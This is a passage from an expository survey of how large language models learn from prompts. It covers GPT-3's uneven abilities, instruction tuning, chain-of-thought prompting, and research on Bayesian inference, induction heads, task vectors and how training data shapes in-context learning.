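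GPT-3 failed at other tasks that look no harder. Neither it nor the smaller models could reverse the letters of a word. Even with examples, it did no better than chance on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On a school reading test it got 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system got 90%. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Yet it scored 65.2% on analogy questions from an old US college entrance exam, on which the average applicant got 57%. Its abilities were broad but far more uneven than an educated person's.

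### Instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting

GPT-3 was still awkward to use, because it continued text and did not reliably treat a prompt as a request. Given "Write a poem about a lighthouse", it might continue with "Write a poem about a ship", because the first line looks like part of a list of exercises. Users got around this by arranging examples so that the answer they wanted was the natural continuation. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found two ways to reduce the need for such prompts.

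The first was instruction tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on many tasks written as instructions. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google did this with a pretrained version of LaMDA in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), and called the result FLAN. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and grouped them by type of task. To test FLAN on one type, such as translation, they left all datasets of that type out of the tuning. FLAN still beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, so some of what it had learned about following instructions carried over to new types of task.

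OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022, on human judgements instead of existing datasets. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

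People were judging how well an answer served the request, so their judgments don't show that the small model had more knowledge or ability. A model can have extensive knowledge and still do badly on that measure if its answers don't address the request. In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning helped large models with unfamiliar tasks but made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at them. This suggests that tuning could not supply the ability on its own and needed a sufficiently capable pretrained model to work on. Tuning the largest InstructGPT also took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Pretraining therefore seems to have provided most of the knowledge and skill, as well as the ability to pick up a task from examples. Tuning made models respond to plain requests, which is how nearly everyone now uses them.

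The second method, chain-of-thought prompting, needs no further training. The user's examples include the reasoning steps as well as the final answers. This helps because a model predicts each token from all the preceding text, including its own output. To answer 24 × 42 directly, it must produce 1,008 without any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 24 × 40 is 960 and 24 × 2 is 48, it only has to add 960 and 48. In a 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues gave eight worked examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%.

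Users can sometimes leave out the examples too. According to a passage added later to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), large models reason step by step with decent accuracy after a simple prompt such as "Let's think step by step". PaLM had no instruction tuning in Wei's experiment and its weights did not change, so the prompt brought out an ability that pretraining had already produced. A low score in the GPT-3 paper may therefore show only that the researchers had not found the right prompt.

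### Which results were gradual?

Most of the scores rise gradually with model size. Few-shot accuracy on Natural Questions, for example, rises at every step in the GPT-3 series: 1.7%, 4.5%, 7.9%, 9.7%, 13.2%, 17.0%, 21.0% and 29.9%. The last gain is the biggest, but it came with a thirteenfold increase in size, while each earlier gain came with less than a threefold increase. On SuperGLUE, few-shot scores rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in size up to 13 billion weights and by 5 to 6 points beyond that, so the largest model scored slightly below the earlier trend.

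Arithmetic ability seems to have arrived much more suddenly. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from under 10% in the model with 13 billion weights to 94.2% in GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, only GPT-3 did noticeably better than chance. Whether these are real jumps depends partly on how the answers are scored, and Brown and colleagues trained no models of intermediate size that could help settle the question.

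Gradual improvement can also look sudden when a score passes a well-known result. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the two next-largest models in the GPT-3 series already had few-shot scores of 51.6% and 57.5%. GPT-3's 71.2% was news because it beat the 68% scored by a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to do tasks from few or no examples as surprising, and "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That is a fair judgement of how useful GPT-2 and GPT-3 were. But examples already more than doubled the Natural Questions score of a model in the GPT-3 series that was slightly smaller than GPT-2. The model, which had 1.3 billion weights, scored 4.4% without examples and 9.7% with them.

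A reader in 2019 could have seen the beginnings of generality in GPT-2, a single model that attempted reading comprehension, translation, summaries and general-knowledge questions without training for any of them. Radford and colleagues presented their work as a move from "narrow experts" towards "competent generalists", and found that scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model's size grew by the same factor. But GPT-2 was competent at very little, and they were sure that it was no better than random on many practical tasks. They had also tested it mainly on standard tasks of the kind that people demonstrate on web pages, so their results could not show whether it would handle a newly invented task. A reader who called GPT-2 a poor general intelligence, rather than a text predictor with some odd side effects, would have been betting that a trend across four models would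 continue in one a hundred times larger.

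## How does predicting the next word produce learning from a prompt?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, yet the model could learn an invented word puzzle from examples in a prompt. It probably gained this ability because its training documents contain patterns that start early and continue later, and a model that detects such a pattern predicts the rest of the document better.

Suppose one training document is a phrasebook with English phrases on the left and Portuguese on the right. At the first entry, nothing before "good morning" shows what will follow it, so the network spreads its probability over many continuations and its loss is high. By the tenth entry, a network that uses the earlier lines can put most of its probability on Portuguese words with the right meaning, while one that ignores them predicts no better than it did at the start. Because training reduces the loss,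 it strengthens the parts of the network that use the earlier lines.

The next training document may be a quiz, a list of chess openings or a table of boiling points. Unlike Portuguese vocabulary, the ability to detect a document's pattern helps predict all of these. Over a huge number of documents, training therefore favours mechanisms that identify the kind of text and continue it accordingly. A few-shot prompt resembles another of these documents, cut off just before an answer.

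In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that any training sequences in which earlier material improves later predictions will produce some kind of in-context learning. Their simplest example is a memory task in which a network sees an item and has to reproduce it after a delay. After training, it can do this with items it didn't see in training. Winograd schemas are a harder example, in which the network has to use information from a few words earlier to work out what a pronoun refers to. They also count following instructions and playing a role as in-context learning. The proposal explains why text prediction should produce some learning from context, but not how far that learning extends to tasks unlike anything in the training text.

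### Inferring the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) expressed the idea mathematically. One of its prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". "A physicist" would have been equally true and grammatical, so the model must have used the examples to determine which kind of fact comes next.

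On their account, a hidden "concept" lies behind every document and governs what follows what, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. The prompt doesn't name its concept, so an ideal predictor considers all the candidates and averages their predictions:

```
p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)
```

The sum runs over the candidate tasks. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, since concepts may vary continuously.) The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

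```
p(task | prompt) ∝ p(task) × p(prompt | task)
```

A task gains weight if it was common to begin with and if it makes the examples in the prompt likely.

Suppose there are only two kinds of document. In nine out of ten documents, a person's name is followed by an occupation, and in the tenth by a nationality, so the odds on nationality start at 1 to 9. If a line like "Albert Einstein was German" is eight times as likely in a nationality document, each such example multiplies those odds by eight. To get a prediction, suppose also that "Polish" follows "Marie Curie was" with probability 0.8 in a nationality document and 0.1 in an occupation document.

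| Examples in the prompt | Odds on nationality | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 8 to 9 | 47% | 43% |
| 2 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 512 to 9 | 98% | 79% |

The loss on "Polish" is about 1.77 with no examples and about 0.24 with three. Training pushes a network towards that lower loss without anyone having to tell it that tasks exist. No weights change while the network reads the prompt, because they already contain the knowledge of both tasks. The examples only shift probability from one task to the other. The shift looks abrupt, from 10% to 88% in two examples, although each example multiplied the odds by the same factor.

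Real prompts are less natural than this. A biography goes from a nationality to an occupation, hardly ever from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a list of examples is an improbable document under every concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the method can still work. If r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between a wrong task and the right one, then after n examples the wrong task's weight relative to the right one changes by a factor of eⁿʳ. In the example above, r is −log 8. r stays negative when each example provides more information about the task than the unnatural transitions between examples destroy. As examples are added, the wrong tasks' weights then shrink toward zero and the prediction becomes the best possible.

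They also built a small artificial language in which every document had a hidden concept, and trained networks on it from scratch. The networks learned in context, and removing the concepts from the data largely removed the ability. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, could do it, which supports Agüera y Arcas's view that the transformer isn't essential. Larger models were better at learning in context than smaller ones, even when both predicted the training text equally well.

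The theorem assumes that the prompt's task is among the candidates. A task missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no number of examples can raise it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a model can learn Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's "equiantonyms" from a prompt. A model may plausibly have "opposites" and "same number of letters" as separate concepts and combine them, but Xie and colleagues did not prove this.

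Real models also don't follow the formula exactly. A Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more example, because if it expected a different average, it should already have changed its prediction. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites experiments in which language models broke this rule. The Bayesian account is best read as describing what training rewards, which a network may only approximate.

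### Induction heads

The formula describes what a good predictor outputs but not how the network computes it. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it at each layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token's vector with those of earlier tokens, weights each earlier token by how well it matches, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current vector.

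Olsson and colleagues studied a simple procedure that two such heads carry out together. For example, a story might mention a character named Orla Venn once and later reach "Orla" again.

1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied into each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "Venn" records that "Orla" came before.
2. A head in a later layer starts from the current token, "Orla", and looks for earlier tokens that came after an "Orla". It finds "Venn".
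3. It raises the probability that "Venn" comes next.

The second head, called the induction head, in general predicts B if A has just appeared and was followed by B earlier in the text. Because this rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, the network can't be looking up the answer in a stored table of common phrases. The mechanism needs two layers, and models with only one don't develop it.

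Exact copying isn't enough for most few-shot tasks. In the French translation prompt ending with "dog →", an induction head would promote "mer", "pain" and "maison" because they followed the earlier arrows. These are French nouns, but none of them means "dog". Olsson and colleagues suggested that larger models have looser induction heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones and predict something similar to what followed. They proposed that heads of this kind might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They had strong causal evidence for this in small models made only of attention layers, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones.

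### Task vectors

Two papers from 2023 offered a better candidate explanation for the French example. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) showed that a model compresses the examples in a prompt into a single vector that represents the task.

*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) illustrates the method with opposites. Researchers run a model on many prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" and record its internal vector at the arrows in one layer. They average these vectors, which mostly cancels out the particular words and leaves what the prompts have in common. When they give the model just a word and an arrow, with no examples, and add the average to its internal state, it tends to answer with the word's opposite.

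In Hendel and colleagues' account, the model's answer depends only on the new input x and the vector θ(S) computed from the set of examples S, so once the model has the vector, it can answer without the examples. Todd and colleagues traced the vector to a small number of attention heads and found that it also works in ordinary prose that looks nothing like the original prompts. To some extent, they could also add two vectors to make a model do a combined task. Researchers still disagree about how the vector forms. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is just a weighted sum of the examples.

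In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the heads that carry task vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

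Disabling the task-vector heads seriously impaired learning from the prompt, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads had a much smaller effect, and part of that effect came from disabling heads that partly do both jobs. When the researchers kept the top task-vector heads active, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

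This doesn't refute Olsson and colleagues, who measured in-context learning in its other sense, as better prediction late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt also found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than task-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Copying a name that appeared earlier helps a lot in predicting ordinary text, but very little in giving the opposite of a new word. Induction heads are essential when the task consists of spotting repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the performance of two small models on artificial token sequences fell to chance when researchers disabled these heads, while disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

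### Learning a rule from numbers

A task vector could simply point to something the model learned in pretraining. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer can learn a rule it has never encountered. They trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on prompts made of numbers instead of text. Each prompt followed a rule of the form y = w · x, where x and w are lists of 20 numbers, and they drew a new random w for each prompt. They showed the model a series of inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict the output for each new input.

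Garg and colleagues then tested the trained model on rules it had not seen. With 20 examples, one for each unknown number in w, the standard statistical method of least squares finds the rule exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. Memory can't explain this, because using the closest of the 32 million rules from training would give an error of about 0.2. Even a model trained on only 10,000 different rules did about as well on new ones.

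A network can fit a new rule to data while its weights stay fixed. The usual way to fit a rule is gradient descent, which starts with a guess, measures the error and adjusts the guess to reduce it. Developers train the network itself the same way. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent.

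The algebra is short. Take N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a first guess of w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives a new w, and the prediction for a new input x follows from it:

```
w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ xᵢ
prediction = w · x = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)
```

An attention head can compute the right-hand side of the second line. It compares the new input with each earlier input (xᵢ · x) and uses the results as weights in a sum of the earlier outputs. With the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), a new input of 4 and a step size of 0.4, this gives 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12, which is correct for the rule y = 3x. One step is enough here because the step size is exactly right for these examples. With a worse step size or more unknowns, the network would need several layers to take several steps.

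When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression problems, it behaved almost exactly like their construction. They had simplified the attention mechanism to make the algebra work, and expected their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process". Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that full transformers can implement both gradient descent and ridge regression, a version of least squares that guards against noise. The transformers they trained gave nearly the same predictions as least squares on noise-free data, and larger ones came closer to the ideal Bayesian predictions.

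Several methods give similar answers on such easy problems, so it is hard to tell which one a network uses. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method than gradient descent, one that also accounts for how the slope changes. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* disputes that they use any of these textbook methods. The best reason for doubt is the finding in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) that transformers cope with mild departures from their training data but get worse under severe ones. The least-squares formula, by contrast, fits a noise-free linear rule whatever the range of the inputs.

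A bigger difference between these experiments and GPT-3 is the training data. Researchers trained these networks on millions of regression problems in the same format as the test, and on nothing else. The results show that a transformer can learn a new rule from its prompt, but not that training on web pages produces a model that does.

### Recognising a task or learning one

For language models, the evidence at first favoured recognition. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task with the answers replaced by random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". If a model learns the task from the examples, this should ruin its performance. Across 26 datasets and six language models, including GPT-3, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. In most follow-up tests, models did much better with examples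 whose answers were all wrong than with no examples.

Scores fell more, usually by 3 to 16 points, when the researchers replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models apparently used the examples to identify the type of text, the possible answers and the format. They could already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. This fits the Bayesian account well, since a wrongly labelled review still makes "classify reviews" far more probable than any other task.

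In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt. Unlike random labels, reversed labels give the model a consistent rule to follow, and that rule contradicts what it learned in pretraining. The researchers still scored the test questions against the correct answers, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%, and one that relies on its earlier knowledge should stay above. The best InstructGPT model went from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Small models hardly changed. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell no lower than chance, so they stopped relying on their earlier knowledge without adopting the new rule.

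In a second test, the labels were "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. This requires little learning from a model that already recognises film reviews, since it only has to find out which of the two words means "good". But the largest models could also learn from labelled examples to sort lists of numbers into two classes, a task that was not familiar to them.

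Instruction tuning made PaLM better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following reversed labels. With reversed labels, the untuned version's accuracy fell to 31%, while the tuned version's never fell below chance. A model can therefore fail to follow reversed labels because it relies heavily on the usual meaning of "positive", even if it can learn from examples.

Later studies of other models also found that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separately measured task recognition and task learning in three families of models. Task recognition works even with random labels, while task learning means picking up a pairing of inputs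 and labels that pretraining did not supply. Only task learning improved with larger models and with more examples.

*Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) also supports the sceptics. It found that adding examples to a prompt often brings memorised training data to the surface, and that where examples helped, performance correlated closely with the amount of memorised data. This doesn't prove that memorisation improved performance, since well-known datasets might be both easier and better memorised, but it is still a good reason to distrust scores on old public tests.

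de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, avoided this problem by using artificial tasks and controlling for memorisation. He argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, in which a learner uses examples to reduce its error on new cases. He then tested how well it works. According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, he gave four models tasks from nine families, such as deciding whether a string of symbols obeys a formal rule, with up to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples. With many examples, it hardly mattered which model he used or how he worded the prompt.

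Accuracy fell when the test cases differed from the examples, especially with chain-of-thought prompts, and it varied a lot between tasks that are formally alike. Someone who had grasped the rule would do equally well in all these cases. de Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is not a robust way to learn. The conclusion applies to only four models, all available by September 2025.

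### Which account has most support

The best-supported account by late 2026 was that language models both recognise familiar tasks and learn new ones from examples, through partly separate mechanisms. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) found signs of this separation in nine models. Copying the activity of one set of components from one prompt to another transferred the type of task, while copying the activity of a different set transferred particular pairs of inputs and outputs.

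The clearest demonstration comes from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), in which the researchers trained very small, two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each symbol depended only on the one before it, according to the sequence's table of probabilities, and the researchers varied the number of tables used in training. With few tables, the network memorised them all. Given a new sequence, it identified which table was in use, formed a task vector and predicted from memory, but it failed on sequences from any other table. With many tables, the network developed a kind of induction head that counted what had followed each symbol so far. Counting needed a longer sequence to predict well, but it worked for tables the network had never seen.

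The same design can therefore do either, depending on how varied its training data is. Web text contains some tasks millions of times and a huge number of others only once or twice, so we would expect a language model to do both. But extending the result from ten symbols to the web is an inference, and nobody has traced the full mechanism in a frontier model.

The other accounts fit into this one fairly well. Bayesian inference explains why training favours both mechanisms. Task vectors are supported by the best causal evidence from real language models, at least for short tasks such as giving opposites, and induction heads explain copying and some simple learning. Gradient descent is the least supported description of what language models do, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from networks trained on regression.

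Recent tests of how well models learn new tasks from a prompt have had mixed results. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) examines audio models and finds that most of their reported successes, such as recognising emotions or spoken commands, involve tasks that were common in training. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, tested text models on rules they were unlikely to know. Each rule was a program in a language of five instructions, and the models had to work out its output from examples. Because there were only 86 million possible programs, Ozelim and Zenil could compute exactly what an ideal Bayesian predictor would predict by averaging over all of them, with more weight on shorter programs.

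The best models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, and larger models generally did better. But in 45 of the 46 set-ups that revealed probabilities, the models' probabilities were further from the ideal ones than random typing would be. For every two tasks the models began to get right after seeing another example, they began to get one wrong that they had previously got right. The ideal predictor lost only one for every nine it gained, and always recovered it. Ozelim and Zenil point out that the models were not told which programming language was in use or that short programs were more likely, so the mismatch in probabilities is not a sign of irrationality. The lost answers are harder to justify, because more evidence should rarely make a good learner worse.

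The difference between recognising a task and learning one matters for the view that general AI arrived gradually. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw narrow systems as limited by what their engineers had foreseen. A model that only recognised tasks would escape that limit, but it could still do only what the writers of its training text had already done. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that models passed the first limit early, since even fairly small ones recognise tasks, and that the ability to go beyond the second grew with model size.

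## Does in-context learning appear suddenly during training?

The clearest case of a sudden start comes from Olsson and colleagues, who saved copies of 34 transformers during training and compared how well each copy predicted the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The gap between the two losses was under 0.15 early on, then grew to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. At a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. The gap grew between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was 1 to 2% of the way through training.

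Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, formed in the same period. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, also fell faster for a while, producing a visible bump. Such bumps are unusual because the curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities would have too small an effect to see. Individual predictions changed in the way induction heads should change them. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

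Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the improvement or merely appeared at the same time. Models with a single layer can't form these heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough to form them, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. Disabling the induction heads in small models made only of attention layers removed almost all of the gap between early and late tokens. In small models of the ordinary design, the same experiment showed that the heads contribute to this gap, but gave less conclusive evidence that they account for most of it.

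The evidence for large models, with up to 13 billion weights, is much weaker. The researchers did not disable heads in them, and they saved a copy only when the number of training steps doubled, so about one copy falls inside the window. They also suggest a rival explanation, that the models learn at this point to combine the work of different layers. That would make induction heads possible, but also other mechanisms that might matter more in a large model.

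Even a firm causal link would not show how much the jump has to do with performing tasks. After the jump, the predictions of a two-layer model and one with 13 billion weights improve by almost the same amount between early and late tokens, although the larger model can do far more from a prompt. The larger model predicts better throughout, and it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt also found that performance on few-shot tasks depends mostly on other heads. The jump is therefore good evidence that models suddenly learn to exploit repetition, but much weaker evidence that they suddenly learn to do tasks.

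### Why the change is abrupt, and when it comes

An induction head is useless until several parts work together. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. Needing every part to work can have this effect because the parts' success rates multiply. If three parts each work half the time, independently of the others, all three work together 12.5% of the time. If each improves to 90%, all three work together 73% of the time.

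*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences of symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted whichever symbols had been common in the sequence so far. Finally, they switched rapidly to counting which symbol followed which. The study found evidence that the simpler second method delayed the switch to this better one.

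Although the change is abrupt, researchers can predict when it will happen. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different settings and fitted a formula for the number of tokens a model reads before induction heads emerge:

```
tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38
```

B is the number of passages the model reads before each weight update, and C is the length of each passage in tokens. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million for 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

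The training text affects how steep the change is. When Aoyama and colleagues selected text with fewer repeated pairs of tokens, induction heads developed more slowly once they had begun to form. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed. In another experiment, 10% of tokens repeated an earlier token in the passage. The heads formed when the repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not when this happened 20% of the time or less.

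With longer passages, the change came after fewer weight updates, because such passages contain more text and more repetition. By contrast, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the waiting time in a minimal artificial task grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues attribute a similar conflict with earlier work to the difficulty of finding the right item among more distractors, which matters most in pure retrieval tasks.

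Other internal changes happen at different points in training. Many models come to direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the emergence of this pattern with that of induction in models of about a billion weights. In those trained on one collection of web text, the two changes were separated by a factor of 10 to 20 in training tokens, and one was gradual while the other was sudden.

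### What the training data must contain

Whether a network learns from context at all depends on its training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight characters with number labels, then a ninth for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels in its weights or look back for a matching character. To see which it did, the researchers tested it on new characters randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, which it could label reliably only by looking back.

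Networks learned to look back at earlier parts of a sequence when the data were "bursty", with the same character appearing several times in one sequence. They also needed many kinds of character, each rare, and performance improved as the number of kinds rose from 100 to 1,600. Giving a character several possible labels helped, as did using different people's handwriting, because both made memorising harder. Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may appear twenty times in one news story and not again for thousands of pages, and the same word can mean different things in different documents.

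In most of these experiments, networks that were better at using context were worse at remembering labels. Networks had both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly like words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never learned to use context on these data. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs learned to use it on a different artificial task, so whether the transformer is essential may depend on the task.

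The variety of training tasks also matters. Garg and colleagues had shown that a transformer trained on millions of linear rules could learn new ones from its prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of training rules to find out how many the transformer needed. Each rule had eight unknown numbers, and each prompt had up to 16 slightly noisy examples. With up to about 64 rules in training, the network behaved like an ideal Bayesian predictor that assumed no other rules were possible, so it did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, which works for any linear rule.

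The researchers located a threshold by training the network on more examples of the same rules. With fewer than about 16,000 rules, extra training made the network rely more on the rules it knew, and its predictions for new rules moved further from those of ridge regression. With more than about 33,000, extra training improved its performance on new rules, even though memorising the old ones would have given a lower training loss. This threshold in the effect of further training was sharp, but performance after any fixed amount of training changed smoothly as rules were added. That change became steeper with more training, and Raventós and colleagues infer that it would be a true jump with unlimited training.

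The threshold rose only modestly for harder problems, reaching about 65,000 rules with 32 unknowns. Nobody knows the corresponding number for language, partly because nobody has a good way to divide web text into tasks and count them.

### An ability that can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the character experiment with up to 100 times as many training steps. The networks' ability to use the context rose to a peak and then gradually disappeared, while their training loss kept falling. They had switched to using memorised labels. This is surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so the networks could have kept relying on the context.

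Deeper networks lost the ability to learn in context about as fast as shallower ones. Training on more kinds of character slowed the loss, as did making some characters much more common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Raventós and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in networks trained on too few rules, which approached the general method before drifting back to the known rules. The turning point took roughly twice as long to arrive when the number of rules quadrupled.

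*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models the two strategies as both competing and cooperating, with the final balance depending on the data. The network kept its ability to learn from context when the character to be labelled exactly matched an example in the context, instead of being another drawing of the same character.

These networks are tiny, and their training data let them do the task entirely without using the context. A language model can't memorise the names in a story nobody has written yet, so it always benefits from using the context. Olsson and colleagues' models showed no decline in their in-context learning score. The experiments show that continued training doesn't guarantee that an ability will last, but they don't show that language models lose in-context learning.

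### What happens after the jump in language models

Recent open models come with copies saved throughout training, and tests of these copies show changes long after induction heads have formed. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models with prompts that define made-up word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud, then asks for the word for many big wugs. The correct answer under the definitions is "wug-or-nak", a combination of endings that does not appear in the prompt. A model that copies the endings from the closest example would answer "wug-or-um" instead.

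To find out what determined the answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the ending in the closest example at first influenced the answer more than the word "many" did. This reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. The model began to pick the right form from four candidates more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and to write it without candidates at about 3.6 trillion. By then it had long been able to do each part of the task separately.

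Models do not always follow this order. Of sixteen other series of checkpoints, only four ended with good accuracy, and only two of those met every test for the same sequence of changes. But *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also found stages in OLMo-2-7B. At the first checkpoint tested, after 42 billion training tokens, the model could already copy a repeated label. By 630 billion, it could also use an item's category to find a label that had appeared only once. The version with 1 billion weights never learned to do this.

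Some of these abilities come and go during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts in which a shallow pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to the first three sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the fourth sum is 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 81% on such prompts after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Models also swung between following and not following reversed labels, such as "negative" for a good film review.

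Noise in testing does not fully explain the swings. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, and the reversals also appeared when the researchers measured probabilities instead of marking answers right or wrong. A single further training step hardly changed the model's behaviour. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. They designed their prompts to be sensitive to that competition. A shift between the mechanisms might make little difference on prompts with no misleading pattern, which would explain the stable scores on ordinary tests. Larger models were steadier on easy tasks but showed the same swings on harder ones.

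### Is few-shot learning continuous with ordinary reading?

In all these experiments, researchers had to choose what to count as in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues think the usual choice is too narrow. They apply the term to any use of earlier text to predict later text, a broad spectrum that includes few-shot learning.

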